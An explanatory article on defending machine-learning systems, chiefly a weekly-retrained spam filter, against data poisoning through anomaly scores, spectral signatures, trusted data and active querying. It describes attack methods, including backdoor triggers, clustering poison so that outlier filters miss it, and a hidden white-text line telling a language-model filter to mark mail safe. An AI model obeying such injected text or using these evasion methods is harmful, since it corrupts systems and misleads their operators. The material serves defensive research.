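# Active-learning defences against deliberately corrupted data

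## Corrupted data and the parts of an active defence

An active-learning defence protects a machine-learning system from deliberately corrupted data by selecting a small part of its training data for a trusted person to check. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and many keep collecting examples from the public after release. Anyone who can supply examples can therefore influence what the system learns. Few organisations can check every example by hand, so the defence must choose which ones the person checks and decide what to do with the rest.

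Operators of email spam filters met this problem early. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) describes how Google counts its users' clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons, rates senders by those counts, and uses the same feedback to infer new filtering rules. Spammers can click the buttons too, and *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked masses of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The example throughout will be a filter of this kind that retrains every week on whatever its users report.

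### Kinds of attack

False reporting on that scale is data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. In the 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured how little poisoning a spam filter can tolerate. They studied SpamBayes, an open-source filter that gives every word a score between 0 and 1. The raw score is s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam in the training set that contains the word and h is the share of good mail that does. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores in a message into a single number. It files the message as good if that number is 0.15 or less, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

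In the experiment, the attacker sent spam filled with ordinary English words. Suppose a training set holds 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in 20 of the good ones and 2 of the spam. Its raw spam score is about 0.09. Adding 100 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to about 0.83, so the word now makes any good message containing it look more like spam. When attack messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, SpamBayes misfiled 36% of the good mail. The 1% figure understates the attacker's effort a little because each attack message was very long. At 2% of the messages, the attack text contained more than six times as many words as the whole original training set.

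In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates an input so that a trained model makes a mistake on it, without altering the training data. Bursztein recalls a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only one of several duplicate attachments, and who filled an invisible one with the names of reputable web domains so that the filter would treat the message as reputable. The security site Securelist also distinguishes evasion from poisoning in discussing DeepQuarantine, a model inside a larger anti-spam system. Evasion often requires direct interaction with the model, which the larger system prevents, and Securelist considers poisoning the far greater danger.

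Prompt injection targets filters built on a language model. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, for example by adding a line of white text to an email telling the model to classify the message as safe. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the weakness to applications that combine untrusted text and the designer's instructions in one prompt. Like evasion, prompt injection requires no access to the training data.

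*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) separates attacks that undermine a model's general performance from attacks that induce a specific behaviour on some of its inputs. The word-stuffed spam was of the first kind. Nelson and colleagues give an example of a targeted attack, which aims at a particular error. A contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the customer's spam folder sends the customer spam mentioning the rival's name, products and staff. In their test, the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target email, and the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. There were only 20 targets, so the figure is rough. The attack can work without affecting the rest of the customer's mail, so the filter's overall accuracy may not reveal it.

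Both of these experiments used clean-label poisoning, in which every example carries a label that a human checker would accept. The attack messages were labelled as spam and were in fact spam, so an analyst who checked only the labels would have passed all of them. Vassilev and colleagues define the term by what the attacker controls, which is the examples but not the labels. This happens, for instance, when malware authors submit files to a service that labels them with antivirus signatures.

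A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A spammer might teach the filter to associate an odd phrase in the signature with good mail, then put the phrase in every later campaign. According to the taxonomy, Gu and colleagues carried out the first such attack in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choosing. The resulting classifier put any image with the patch into that class. The attacker has to reach the system twice, first to poison the training set and later to present the trigger.

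### Malice, error and drift

Most wrong labels in a spam filter's training data are mistakes rather than sabotage by spammers. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite error rates of 3% to 7% among people asked to sort email, while the best filters, given accurate labels, err on about 0.5%. They also compared volunteers' labels for 80,476 messages with careful labels from the organisers of a filtering competition. The volunteers labelled 3,596 of the 34,208 good messages as spam and 1,939 of the 46,268 spam messages as good. Two volunteers who judged the same message disagreed about one time in ten.

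These errors would be easier to handle if they were random. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, tried several ways of making filters tolerate wrong labels. These methods worked on uniformly scattered errors, but the errors that real users made remained hard to handle.

Data can also mislead a filter when every label is correct. Taylor and colleagues note that the source and content of a phishing campaign can change by the hour, so last week's training set may describe mail that nobody sends any more. User reports are also a skewed sample of the mail, because users report only the filter's mistakes, many never report anything, and many rarely open the spam folder. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, and the operator treats unreported mail as good, most copies enter the training set with the wrong label,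 even though nobody has deliberately corrupted the data.

Accident and malice can produce identical data. For example, a click of "Not Spam" on an advertising newsletter may come from a customer who likes the newsletter or from an account that the advertiser controls. The stored message and label are the same either way, so no calculation on that record alone can tell the two apart. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that, without some assumption about how the training data is structured, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs in the data naturally. A phrase that always accompanies good mail could be a planted trigger or a company's standard footer. They therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and derive a detection algorithm with guarantees, which no longer hold if an attacker uses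 a weaker feature.

The same ambiguity exists in trained models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that small patches acted like backdoor triggers in image classifiers trained on clean data.

A detector can find suspicious data, but other evidence is needed to show intent. Suppose that, of 10,000 reports, 600 are honest mistakes and 100 are deliberately false. A detector that perfectly identified wrong labels would return 700 reports, six in seven of them honest mistakes. For telling the two apart, evidence about who sent the reports is more useful than further study of the messages. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor propose a filter that tracks each user's reporting behaviour and relies on the reporters who have proved trustworthy. Bursztein recommends capping how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply.

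The reason a label is wrong may not affect the filter's accuracy, but it matters when designing a defence. Accidental errors do not change when a defence is added, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the corruption to pass it, will look for whatever the operator has stopped checking.

### Learning by asking

Active learning began as a way to save labelling work. In ordinary supervised learning, somebody labels a set of examples and the model learns from all of them. In active learning, the system starts with a few labels and a large pool of unchecked examples, and chooses which examples in the pool to ask about. Each request is a query, and the person or trusted source who answers it is the oracle. An acquisition function ranks the pool by how useful each query would be. A common choice ranks highest the examples the current model is least certain about. For SpamBayes,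 these would be messages scoring between 0.15 and 0.9. After the oracle answers, the model retrains with the new labels, which changes its uncertainties and therefore the ranking.

Active learning reduces the time analysts spend labelling examples the classifier already gets right. If the pool holds a million messages and an analyst can read 200 a day, a random 200 will be mostly mail the filter already sorts correctly. *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014) argues that security needs active learning more than other fields do, because attackers keep trying to evade and confuse classifiers, so defenders constantly need new labels.

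*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) gives some idea of how much fresh labels help. It compared two detectors for reverse shells, a technique by which a compromised computer opens a connection that lets an intruder control it. One detector was trained once. The other started from the same training set and was retrained every day with labels from completed investigations. The retrained detector caught all 43 attacks that the fixed one caught and 10 more, and raised 77 fewer false alarms. Investigations are a much better source of labels than anonymous clicks, however, and the trial did not test the effect of dishonest labels.

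Anomaly detection can flag an example without having seen a similar attack before. The method builds a description of normal data and gives each example an anomaly score, which measures how much the example differs from the expected data. Bursztein describes a case from late 2017, when a rising bitcoin price drew people into mining the currency on Google's cloud computers without paying. Google had not foreseen the scale of the abuse, but its anomaly detector caught the miners because a machine that starts mining uses its resources in a pattern quite different from an ordinary customer's.

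The operator sets a cutoff to turn scores into flags. The detection rate is the share of corrupted items flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean items flagged. The chance that a flagged item is corrupt depends on both rates and on how common corruption is. If 100 of 10,000 reports are malicious, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate flags 90 malicious reports and 495 honest ones. Deleting everything flagged would remove more than five honest reports for each malicious one.

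Poison that resembles normal data also lowers the detection rate. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean mathematics exercises for training a language model. They set each anomaly detector to flag 2% of the data, about the true share of poison. The best detector missed most of the poison and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The poisoned examples were well-written exercises on the right subject and contained nothing harmful for a filter to detect.

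### The defence as a loop

An active defence combines the two methods, using scores to choose which data to check and an oracle to resolve the cases that the scores leave uncertain. It repeats four steps: scoring, querying, deciding and updating.

In the spam example, the system gives each report a numerical score as it comes in, based on the message, the label and perhaps the reporter's history. The acquisition function then chooses which 200 of the week's reports to query, and an analyst reads them. The operator uses the analyst's answers to decide which reports to trust, and can apply them to many reports outside the 200. If nine of ten sampled reports from one cluster of new accounts prove false, the operator has good reason to discard the cluster's other reports unread. Where the answers leave a case open, the system can abstain, which means declining to predict or act on an input, usually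 so that someone can check it.

Updating means retraining the filter on the data that survived and using the answers to revise the scores and reporter ratings. Bursztein suggests two safeguards. The operator can run the new filter beside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed, and can refuse to launch any filter that fails on a "golden" dataset, a curated collection of attacks and normal mail. The safeguards matter because each round builds on the last. If the scores depend on the current filter, poison that slips through this week can make similar poison look more normal next week. Vassilev and colleagues point to the same weakness in the attacks on Gmail, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which relied on the system updating itself after release.

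The loop can protect a system in use as well as during training. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes the inputs it is unsure about to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers found 100 (about 2%) that attackers had manipulated, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image. Even at that rate, the analysts' review may be worthwhile because the detector could not classify these inputs confidently.

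### What the attacker may control

An attacker may control part of the pool, some of the answers, or the inputs the system receives in operation. Each kind of control threatens a different step of the loop.

Control of the pool is the easiest to obtain, since anyone can send email. It allows poisoning and gives the attacker influence over which examples the defence asks about. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can also target the acquisition function itself. Control of the answers corrupts the part of the loop that is supposed to correct everything else. A company that treats its users' clicks as the oracle already gives spammers this control, so the example needs a company analyst as well as the users' reports. Control of operational inputs allows evasion and prompt injection, and lets the attacker present a backdoor's trigger.

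Any result about a defence depends on which of these powers the attacker is assumed to have. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its header, and that every attack message would enter training labelled "spam". They point out that an attacker who could also get messages into training labelled as good mail might do worse damage.

The questions a defence asks can also reveal information useful to an attacker. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting each user's spam folder by spam score, which would have helped users find and correct the filter's mistakes. But spammers keep their own accounts to test whether their mail gets through, and the sorted folder would have shown them how close each blocked message had come to reaching the inbox.

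### Two meanings of "active"

Researchers call a defence active if it asks a trusted checker about chosen examples, as in the loop above, or if it tests the data or the model by changing something on purpose to reveal corruption.

A clear example of a test is Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), built by Nelson and colleagues. To judge one email, RONI draws 20 messages to train on and 50 to validate on, trains the filter once with the suspect email and once without it, and compares the mistakes on the 50. It repeats this with five random draws and rejects the email if the average harm is large. RONI separated the word-stuffed spam from ordinary spam without error. Every attack message reduced the number of good messages filed correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a cutoff between the two was enough. The trial was small, with 120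 ordinary spam messages, and a training set of only 20 exaggerates the influence of any single email. Nelson and colleagues call the results preliminary.

RONI failed against the targeted attack. The contractor's spam harms the filtering of only one future email, the rival's bid, and the 50 validation messages may include nothing like it. Tests of this kind detect only damage that affects the validation messages. They also depend on correct labels in the validation set, so an operator whose labels come from the public would need a trusted checker before running the test.

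Other tests examine the finished model. Trigger reconstruction, which Vassilev and colleagues date to a system called NeuralCleanse, searches for a pattern that reliably pushes inputs into the wrong class, on the theory that such a pattern is probably a planted trigger. The search generally assumes a fixed pattern, so triggers that change with the input can defeat it. Model inspection can go further by training a second classifier to recognise models with backdoors, but this requires first training thousands of example models. These tests don't require anyone to label individual training examples. However, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* found patches that act as triggers in clean classifiers, so a search may find a working trigger in a model that nobody attacked, and someone still has to judge where it came from.

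## Anomaly scores for training data

The loop begins with a score, which for training data is usually an anomaly score. Using one rests on three premises: poison must change the model to do harm, it must differ from the clean data to change the model, and the defender must be able to measure that difference. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) reason from the attacker's side that poison resembling the clean data would barely alter what the model learns, so an attacker has to place it away from the clean data. If all three premises hold, an operator can delete the most unusual examples and train safely on the rest.

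The premise that poison must change the model is the safest of the three, since poison that changes nothing is harmless even if it stays in the training set. But the change may be tiny. The contractor in the earlier example only needs the filter to misfile one email, and Koh and colleagues point to an attack that uses about 50 poisoned examples to cause an error on one test input. Whether the other two premises hold depends on the data and the score.

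### Distance, loss and influence

The simplest scores treat each example as a point in space, with one coordinate for each feature, such as the number of times a word occurs. The distance score is

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

where x is the example, y is its label, μ_y is the average of all the examples with that label, and the bars denote straight-line distance. A nearest-neighbour score instead measures how far x is from the k-th closest example, often with k = 5. A third version, the slab score, counts only distance along the line joining the two class averages, because movement in that direction matters most to a classifier.

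Suppose a spam filter counts the sales words and links in each message. Four legitimate messages labelled "good" sit at (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), and a spammer gets a fifth message, at (7, 2), into the same class. The spammer's message is 4 away from the average of all five, (3, 2), while no legitimate message is more than 2 away. It is also 4 away from its nearest neighbour, while every legitimate message has a neighbour about 1.4 away. Either distance can serve as an anomaly score, and deleting the message with the highest score removes the spammer's message in both cases.

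A loss score measures how badly the trained model fits an example. For a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, the loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where f(x) is the model's output and y is +1 for good mail and −1 for spam. If the filter's output is 4.5 minus the number of sales words, all four honest messages have a loss of 0 and the poisoned one has a loss of 3.5. But the score exposes poisoned examples only while the attack is failing. If enough similar messages moved the filter's boundary from 4.5 sales words to 9, the poisoned message would also have a loss of 0.

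Scores based on training dynamics track each example's loss during training rather than only at the end, because the model may learn poison at a different rate from clean data. A result from Koh and colleagues suggests that this could make attacks harder. They designed attacks against a fully trained linear model, then had the defender make only one pass through the data. The attacks still got past the other filters tested, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage.

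An influence score estimates how the model's loss on held-out examples would change if the defender removed one training example. Reject On Negative Impact, the test described earlier, measures this by retraining, which is slow. Influence functions approximate it without retraining. Removing example z from a training set of n examples changes the held-out loss by roughly

(1/n) · gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss, which gives the direction in which the example pulls the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The vector g is the gradient of the held-out loss, which determines whether the change helps or hurts. A negative result means the model would do better without z.

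The spam example is small enough to calculate this exactly. Let the model be the average of the good mail, and let its loss be the squared distance from that average to a held-out good message at (2, 2). With all five messages, the average is (3, 2) and the loss is 1. Removing the poisoned message reduces the loss to 0, and no other removal reduces it. Removing the honest message at (3, 2) leaves the loss at 1, and removing any of the other three honest messages raises it to between 1.6 and 2.3.

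Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, describe influence as a way to pick out examples for a person to investigate, which is how an active defence would use it. However, the score has the same blind spot as Reject On Negative Impact, so it is poorly suited to catching targeted attacks and backdoors. Attackers can also use influence functions, and one of the attacks that Koh and colleagues built uses them to work out where poison would do the most damage.

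### Spectral signatures

All of these scores judge examples one at a time, and a backdoored image may differ from a clean one by a single pixel. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look instead for a direction that a group of examples has in common. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a neural network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each class, record the network's internal representation R(x) of every example, meaning the list of numbers that one of its later layers produces, and subtract the class average R̄.
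3. Find the direction v in which these centred representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples in every class. The number deleted per class is 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.
6. Retrain the network from scratch on what remains.

In the spam example, subtracting the average (3, 2) leaves sales-word values of −2, 0, −1, −1 and 4, and link values of 0, 0, −1, 1 and 0. The squares sum to 22 for sales words and 2 for links, and the cross-products sum to zero, so v points along the sales-word axis. The scores are 4, 0, 1 and 1 for the honest messages and 16 for the poisoned one.

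The method works because a group of similar outliers increases the variance of the data in their direction. If a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, and the means of the poisoned and clean data differ by Δ, the variance in the direction of Δ grows by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Once that growth outweighs the ordinary variation in the class, v turns towards the poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups, apart from a small fraction of each, whenever ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The less poison there is, the further apart the means must be for the guarantee to apply, from about 7.7σ with 10% poison to about 11σ with 5%. The constant 6 is loose, and the method can succeed at shorter distances.

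The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Each test added 250 or 500 mislabelled images carrying a trigger to one class. The method often removed all of them. In its worst result, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the retrained network misclassified only 2% of images with the trigger, down from 74% and close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. That backdoor was also the weakest in the main set of tests, which fits the idea that the method detects a backdoor by the same signal the backdoor depends on.

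The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison. The difference between poisoned and clean images was measurable only in features that the network had learned, partly from the poison itself. The defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so the method deletes images from all ten. With an upper bound of 250 poisoned images, it deletes 375 from each class, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean. Deleting them did not noticeably reduce accuracy in these tests.

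These backdoors used mislabelled images and visible triggers. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images that were correctly labelled and had no visible trigger. Of 800 images in a class, 100 were poisoned. The defence was given the class to search and could select about 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in its best case. Their representations were too close to those of the clean images for the method to separate them.

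### Does poison have to look unusual?

Many early attacks produced obvious outliers, because their designers aimed for maximum damage and ignored detection. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past common outlier filters. But a filter that stops those attacks may still fail against an adaptive attacker.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to bound the damage from every possible attack on a given filter. Suppose the filter accepts only points inside a fixed region F, such as everything within a certain distance of its class average. For any model θ, define

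U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point in F)

where ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Against a given model, the attacker can do no better than place all the poison at the worst point in F. The defender trains to minimise loss, so the final training loss cannot exceed U(θ), whichever θ one chooses. The algorithm therefore looks for the θ with the smallest U. It finds the worst point that the filter would accept, adjusts the model to cope with it, and repeats. The smallest U is the bound, and the list of worst points is itself an attack, which shows how close the bound is to real damage.

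The bound assumes that test loss is close to training loss and that the filter removes little useful data. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks, and a clean starting dataset. It is therefore a tool for judging a filter during design.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that knew the true class averages on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. Even with 30% poison, none of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%. The certified upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. For IMDB reviews, which the classifier had to sort into positive and negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same kind of filter. They attribute the difference to the number of features, nearly 90,000 in the review data, many of them irrelevant to the task.

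Having many features helps the attacker. Suppose every message has 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary message is then about √10,000 = 100 away from the class average. An attacker can put all the poisoned messages exactly 100 away in the same direction, and their distance scores will be normal. If they make up 3% of the class, they move its average by three standard deviations in that direction. A spectral score would be more likely to detect the poisoning, because the variance in that direction would rise from 1 to about 292.

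Koh and colleagues then built attacks meant to pass several filters at once. They tested them separately against five filters: distance to the class average, the slab score, loss, nearest neighbours, and distance from the main directions in which the data varies. Each filter deleted the most anomalous 5% of every class. The attacker added only 3% poison, so each filter could have deleted all of it. The error of a linear classifier still rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. The Enron attack used about 124 poisoned messages. The dogs-and-fish classifier's error rose from 1% to 8%, and the error of the classifier for 1s and 7s barely changed, as the earlier bounds had suggested.

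The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the training method, and the attack had to pass only automatic filters. Koh and colleagues note that a poisoned message might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a human reader could reject it at once. Clean-label poison, by contrast, can pass a human check but still be a statistical outlier. This difference is a good reason to combine anomaly scores with human checking.

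The assumption that poisoned data must look unusual holds for some datasets but not others. Better outlier detectors may not solve this problem. Koh and colleagues argue that, for many natural distributions, an attacker could substantially skew the data's averages even if the defender had a perfect model of the clean data.

### How poisoned examples hide one another

Most filters learn what is normal from the same data they are supposed to clean. In the spam example, suppose the attacker adds a second message 0.1 away from the first. The nearest-neighbour score of each poisoned message drops from 4 to 0.1, the lowest in the class. The distance score still works, because two messages do not move the average far enough. With four poisoned messages at (7, 2), however, the average moves to (4.5, 2), and both the distance score and the spectral score fail:

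| Message | Distance, one poisoned | Distance, four poisoned | Spectral, one poisoned | Spectral, four poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (1, 2) | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4 | 12.25 |
| Honest (3, 2) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Honest (2, 1) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Honest (2, 3) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Poisoned (7, 2) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 16 | 6.25 |

Three of the four honest messages now have a higher distance score than the poison, so the filter would delete them first. The spectral score does no better than chance.

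Attackers can cluster poisoned points with little loss of effectiveness. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of linear classifier and a fixed filter region that is convex in each class, an attacker can use just two distinct points, one in each class, to produce any model that many scattered points could produce. Clustering also helped against their filter that flags points outside the data's main directions of variation, because a tight cluster can become one of those directions. Spectral signatures use the same decomposition but flag points that lie far out along the main direction.

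Averages are harder to corrupt than neighbourhoods, but attackers can still corrupt them. Steinhardt and colleagues tested their filter with class averages estimated from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the error rose to 40% for the handwritten digits and 22% for dogs and fish, compared with at most 4% when the filter used the true averages. Both tasks remained safe at 5% poison or less.

Spectral signatures have shown the same weakness in recent tests. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) added a small white square to some CIFAR-10 images and relabelled them all as one class. The study also tried activation clustering, which splits each class's internal representations into two groups and flags the smaller group if it holds at most 35% of the class. It reports the spectral results as AUROC, the chance that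 a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Share of training set poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Spectral AUROC | Clustering detection rate | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 92% | 92% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96% | 97% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% | 97% |

At the 10% dose, the target class contained 5,000 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones. The average then lay midway between the two groups, as in the spam example with four poisoned messages, and neither group was small enough for the clustering method to flag. Part of the fall in AUROC comes from ranking images within each class, because this would limit even a perfect ranking to about 0.78 at this dose, but 0.545 is far below that. An operator who counted labels would have noticed that one class had doubled in size.

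The methods did much better on a collection of chest X-rays, where the spectral AUROC stayed at 0.89 or above and clustering found at least 99.5% of the poison at every dose. On CIFAR-10 with no poison present, clustering also wrongly flagged 3% or more of the images in two of five runs and none in the other three.

Spectral scores can also miss small amounts of poison. *CatBack* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack on tabular data, reports that spectral signatures failed to detect or remove the poison in more than 75% of cases, and that poison was harder to detect at lower poisoning rates. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) found spectral signatures unreliable for code-writing models when the poison had no explicit trigger. Some subtle poison can still be detected. A statistical test in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*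 (2025) detected Witches' Brew, which slightly alters training images so that the model misclassifies one particular image that the attacker did not alter.

### A small trusted set

A defender can keep corrupted data from shifting the average by fitting the score only to examples that someone has checked. If the four honest messages in the spam example are known to be clean, the average stays at (2, 2). Every honest message is then 1 away from the average and every poisoned message is 5 away, however many copies the attacker adds.

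Paudice and colleagues tested this approach with linear classifiers. They fitted a separate outlier detector to the trusted examples of each class and discarded any new example that scored above a cutoff, such as the 99th percentile of those trusted examples' scores. On Spambase, a collection of spam and ordinary email, they used 200 trusted messages and 200 for training. Adding 20% poison raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5% without a filter, but only to 11.4% with a nearest-neighbour filter. For handwritten 1s and 7s, the same proportion of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1% without the filter and to about 7% with it.

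The attack in those tests was not designed to avoid detection. When the attacker only flipped the labels of real emails, the filter was less effective and reduced the error on Spambase from 18.0% to 14.9%. Relabelled emails are still real, so they tend to lie closer to the rest of the data than artificial ones.

Trusted data is expensive, and a defender with enough of it could train on it alone. The trusted data also has to be very clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of five defences that rely on trusted data, and all five collapsed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. One did worse than guessing after a single poisoned image got into a trusted set of 100. Clean-label poison makes this a serious problem because human checkers often miss it.

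SAGE makes use of the poison that checkers do find. It keeps a small set of examples that an expert has verified as either clean or poisoned, and compares every other training example with them. The estimated chance that an example x is poisoned is

p(x) = Σ w_j g_j / Σ w_j, with w_j = exp(τ · sim(x, x_j))

where g_j is 1 if verified example j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim measures how similar two images' features are, and τ sets how much the closest matches count. Suppose x has a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poison and 0.7 to one verified clean image, and τ is 10. The poison then gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the clean image, and p(x) is about 0.88. The features come from a network trained on a separate image collection, so the poison cannot distort them.

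Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against three clean-label attacks that use no trigger. SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every setting, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. It discarded fewer than 1,000 images, less than 2% of the training set, and roughly half or more of them were poisoned. Spreading the verified clean examples across the classes mattered more than having many of them.

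These results are much stronger than those of the filters that only look for outliers, but SAGE needs examples of the poison to start. Koh and colleagues warned about this kind of defence in 2018 because future poison need not resemble past poison. An attacker who changes methods can make the verified examples less useful, and the operator then has to find new ones by checking data the score does not yet flag.

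## Choosing which examples to have checked

An operator looking for poison that no score yet flags must choose which examples an analyst should check. Suppose the analyst can check 1,000 examples out of a million and always recognises a corrupted one. A real analyst could miss clean-label poison, whose labels look correct, but assuming perfect recognition keeps the analyst's mistakes out of the comparison between query rules.

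### What each rule is good at finding

Uncertainty sampling, the common choice, queries the examples closest to the model's decision boundary. Committee disagreement trains several models and queries the examples where their predictions differ.

These rules can rank the same messages differently. If two spam filters both give a message a 50% chance of being spam, the message may simply be ambiguous, and a label might teach them little. If one filter gives it 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but one of them is badly wrong and a label would show which. A common measure of disagreement, known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is

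D(x) = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m)

where p_m is the prediction of model m and p̄ is the average prediction. H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p summed over the classes, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.69 for an even choice between two classes. D is 0 for the first message and 0.49 for the second.

Expected utility estimates directly how much a label would help. For each candidate x, the system assumes each possible label y in turn, retrains, and estimates the new model's accuracy A(x, y). It then averages over the labels:

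U(x) = Σ p(y | x) · A(x, y)

With two possible labels, choosing one example to check from a pool of a million would take two million retrainings, so the exact calculation is practical only for small pools.

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, compared several selection rules on the task of telling handwritten 5s from 6s. Their classifier started with ten labelled digits and requested further labels one at a time from a pool of 190. Without an attacker, uncertainty sampling did best. Expected utility reduced the error fastest at first but ended with a worse boundary, and it tended to choose too many examples from one class. Random selection was less accurate than uncertainty sampling, but it was much more robust once an attacker began planting examples on the boundary. Miller and colleagues recommend mixing rules, including some uncertainty sampling because it is good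 at discovering classes that nobody has labelled yet.

A defender can also use the anomaly and influence scores described earlier as query rules, sending the analyst the highest-scoring examples. A random audit selects examples by chance, without using any scores.

| Rule | Queries first | Good at finding | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Examples near the decision boundary | Ambiguous cases and new kinds of data | Poison the model classifies with confidence |
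| Committee disagreement | Examples on which models differ | Areas where the models need more data | Poison that every model has learned |
| Expected utility | Examples whose labels should raise accuracy most | Labels that improve the model quickly | Corruption with little effect on overall accuracy |
| High anomaly score | Examples unlike the rest | Crude poison, along with unusual honest data | Poison that resembles clean data |
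| High influence | Examples whose removal would most reduce the held-out loss | Poison that lowers general accuracy | Targeted attacks and backdoors |
| Random audit | No example in particular | The overall rate of corruption | Rare poison |

### Useful examples and suspicious ones

Uncertainty sampling selects examples near the decision boundary without using their existing labels. Those labels may be correct, and corrupted examples may lie far from the boundary, so a rule for finding wrong labels has to use the existing labels.

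Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, set out to correct as many wrong labels as possible with a fixed number of new ones. For an example with one stored label, their score is

Φ(x) = −ln p(stored label) − H(p)

The first term is large when the model gives the stored label a low probability. The second lowers the priority of ambiguous examples, because people disagree about them and settling each one takes more votes. Four messages show how this ranking differs from uncertainty:

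| Message | Stored label | Model's probability of spam | Uncertainty, H | Label-error score, Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 97% | 0.13 | 3.37 |
| B | Good | 70% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| C | Good | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| D | Spam | 97% | 0.13 | −0.10 |

Uncertainty sampling would query C first, since its label would be most informative about where the boundary lies. The label-error score ranks A first. A might be a false "Not Spam" report from a spammer, and uncertainty sampling would leave it almost until last. Neither rule gives D priority, although the word-stuffed spam described earlier would look just like D once the filter had trained on that spam.

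To clean a dataset, the system takes the highest-ranked example and asks annotators to label it, one at a time, until one label has more votes than any other. The stored label counts as a vote, so confirming a correct label can take a single new vote, while overturning a wrong one takes at least two. The system then moves to the next example, and from time to time it updates the model with the corrected labels.

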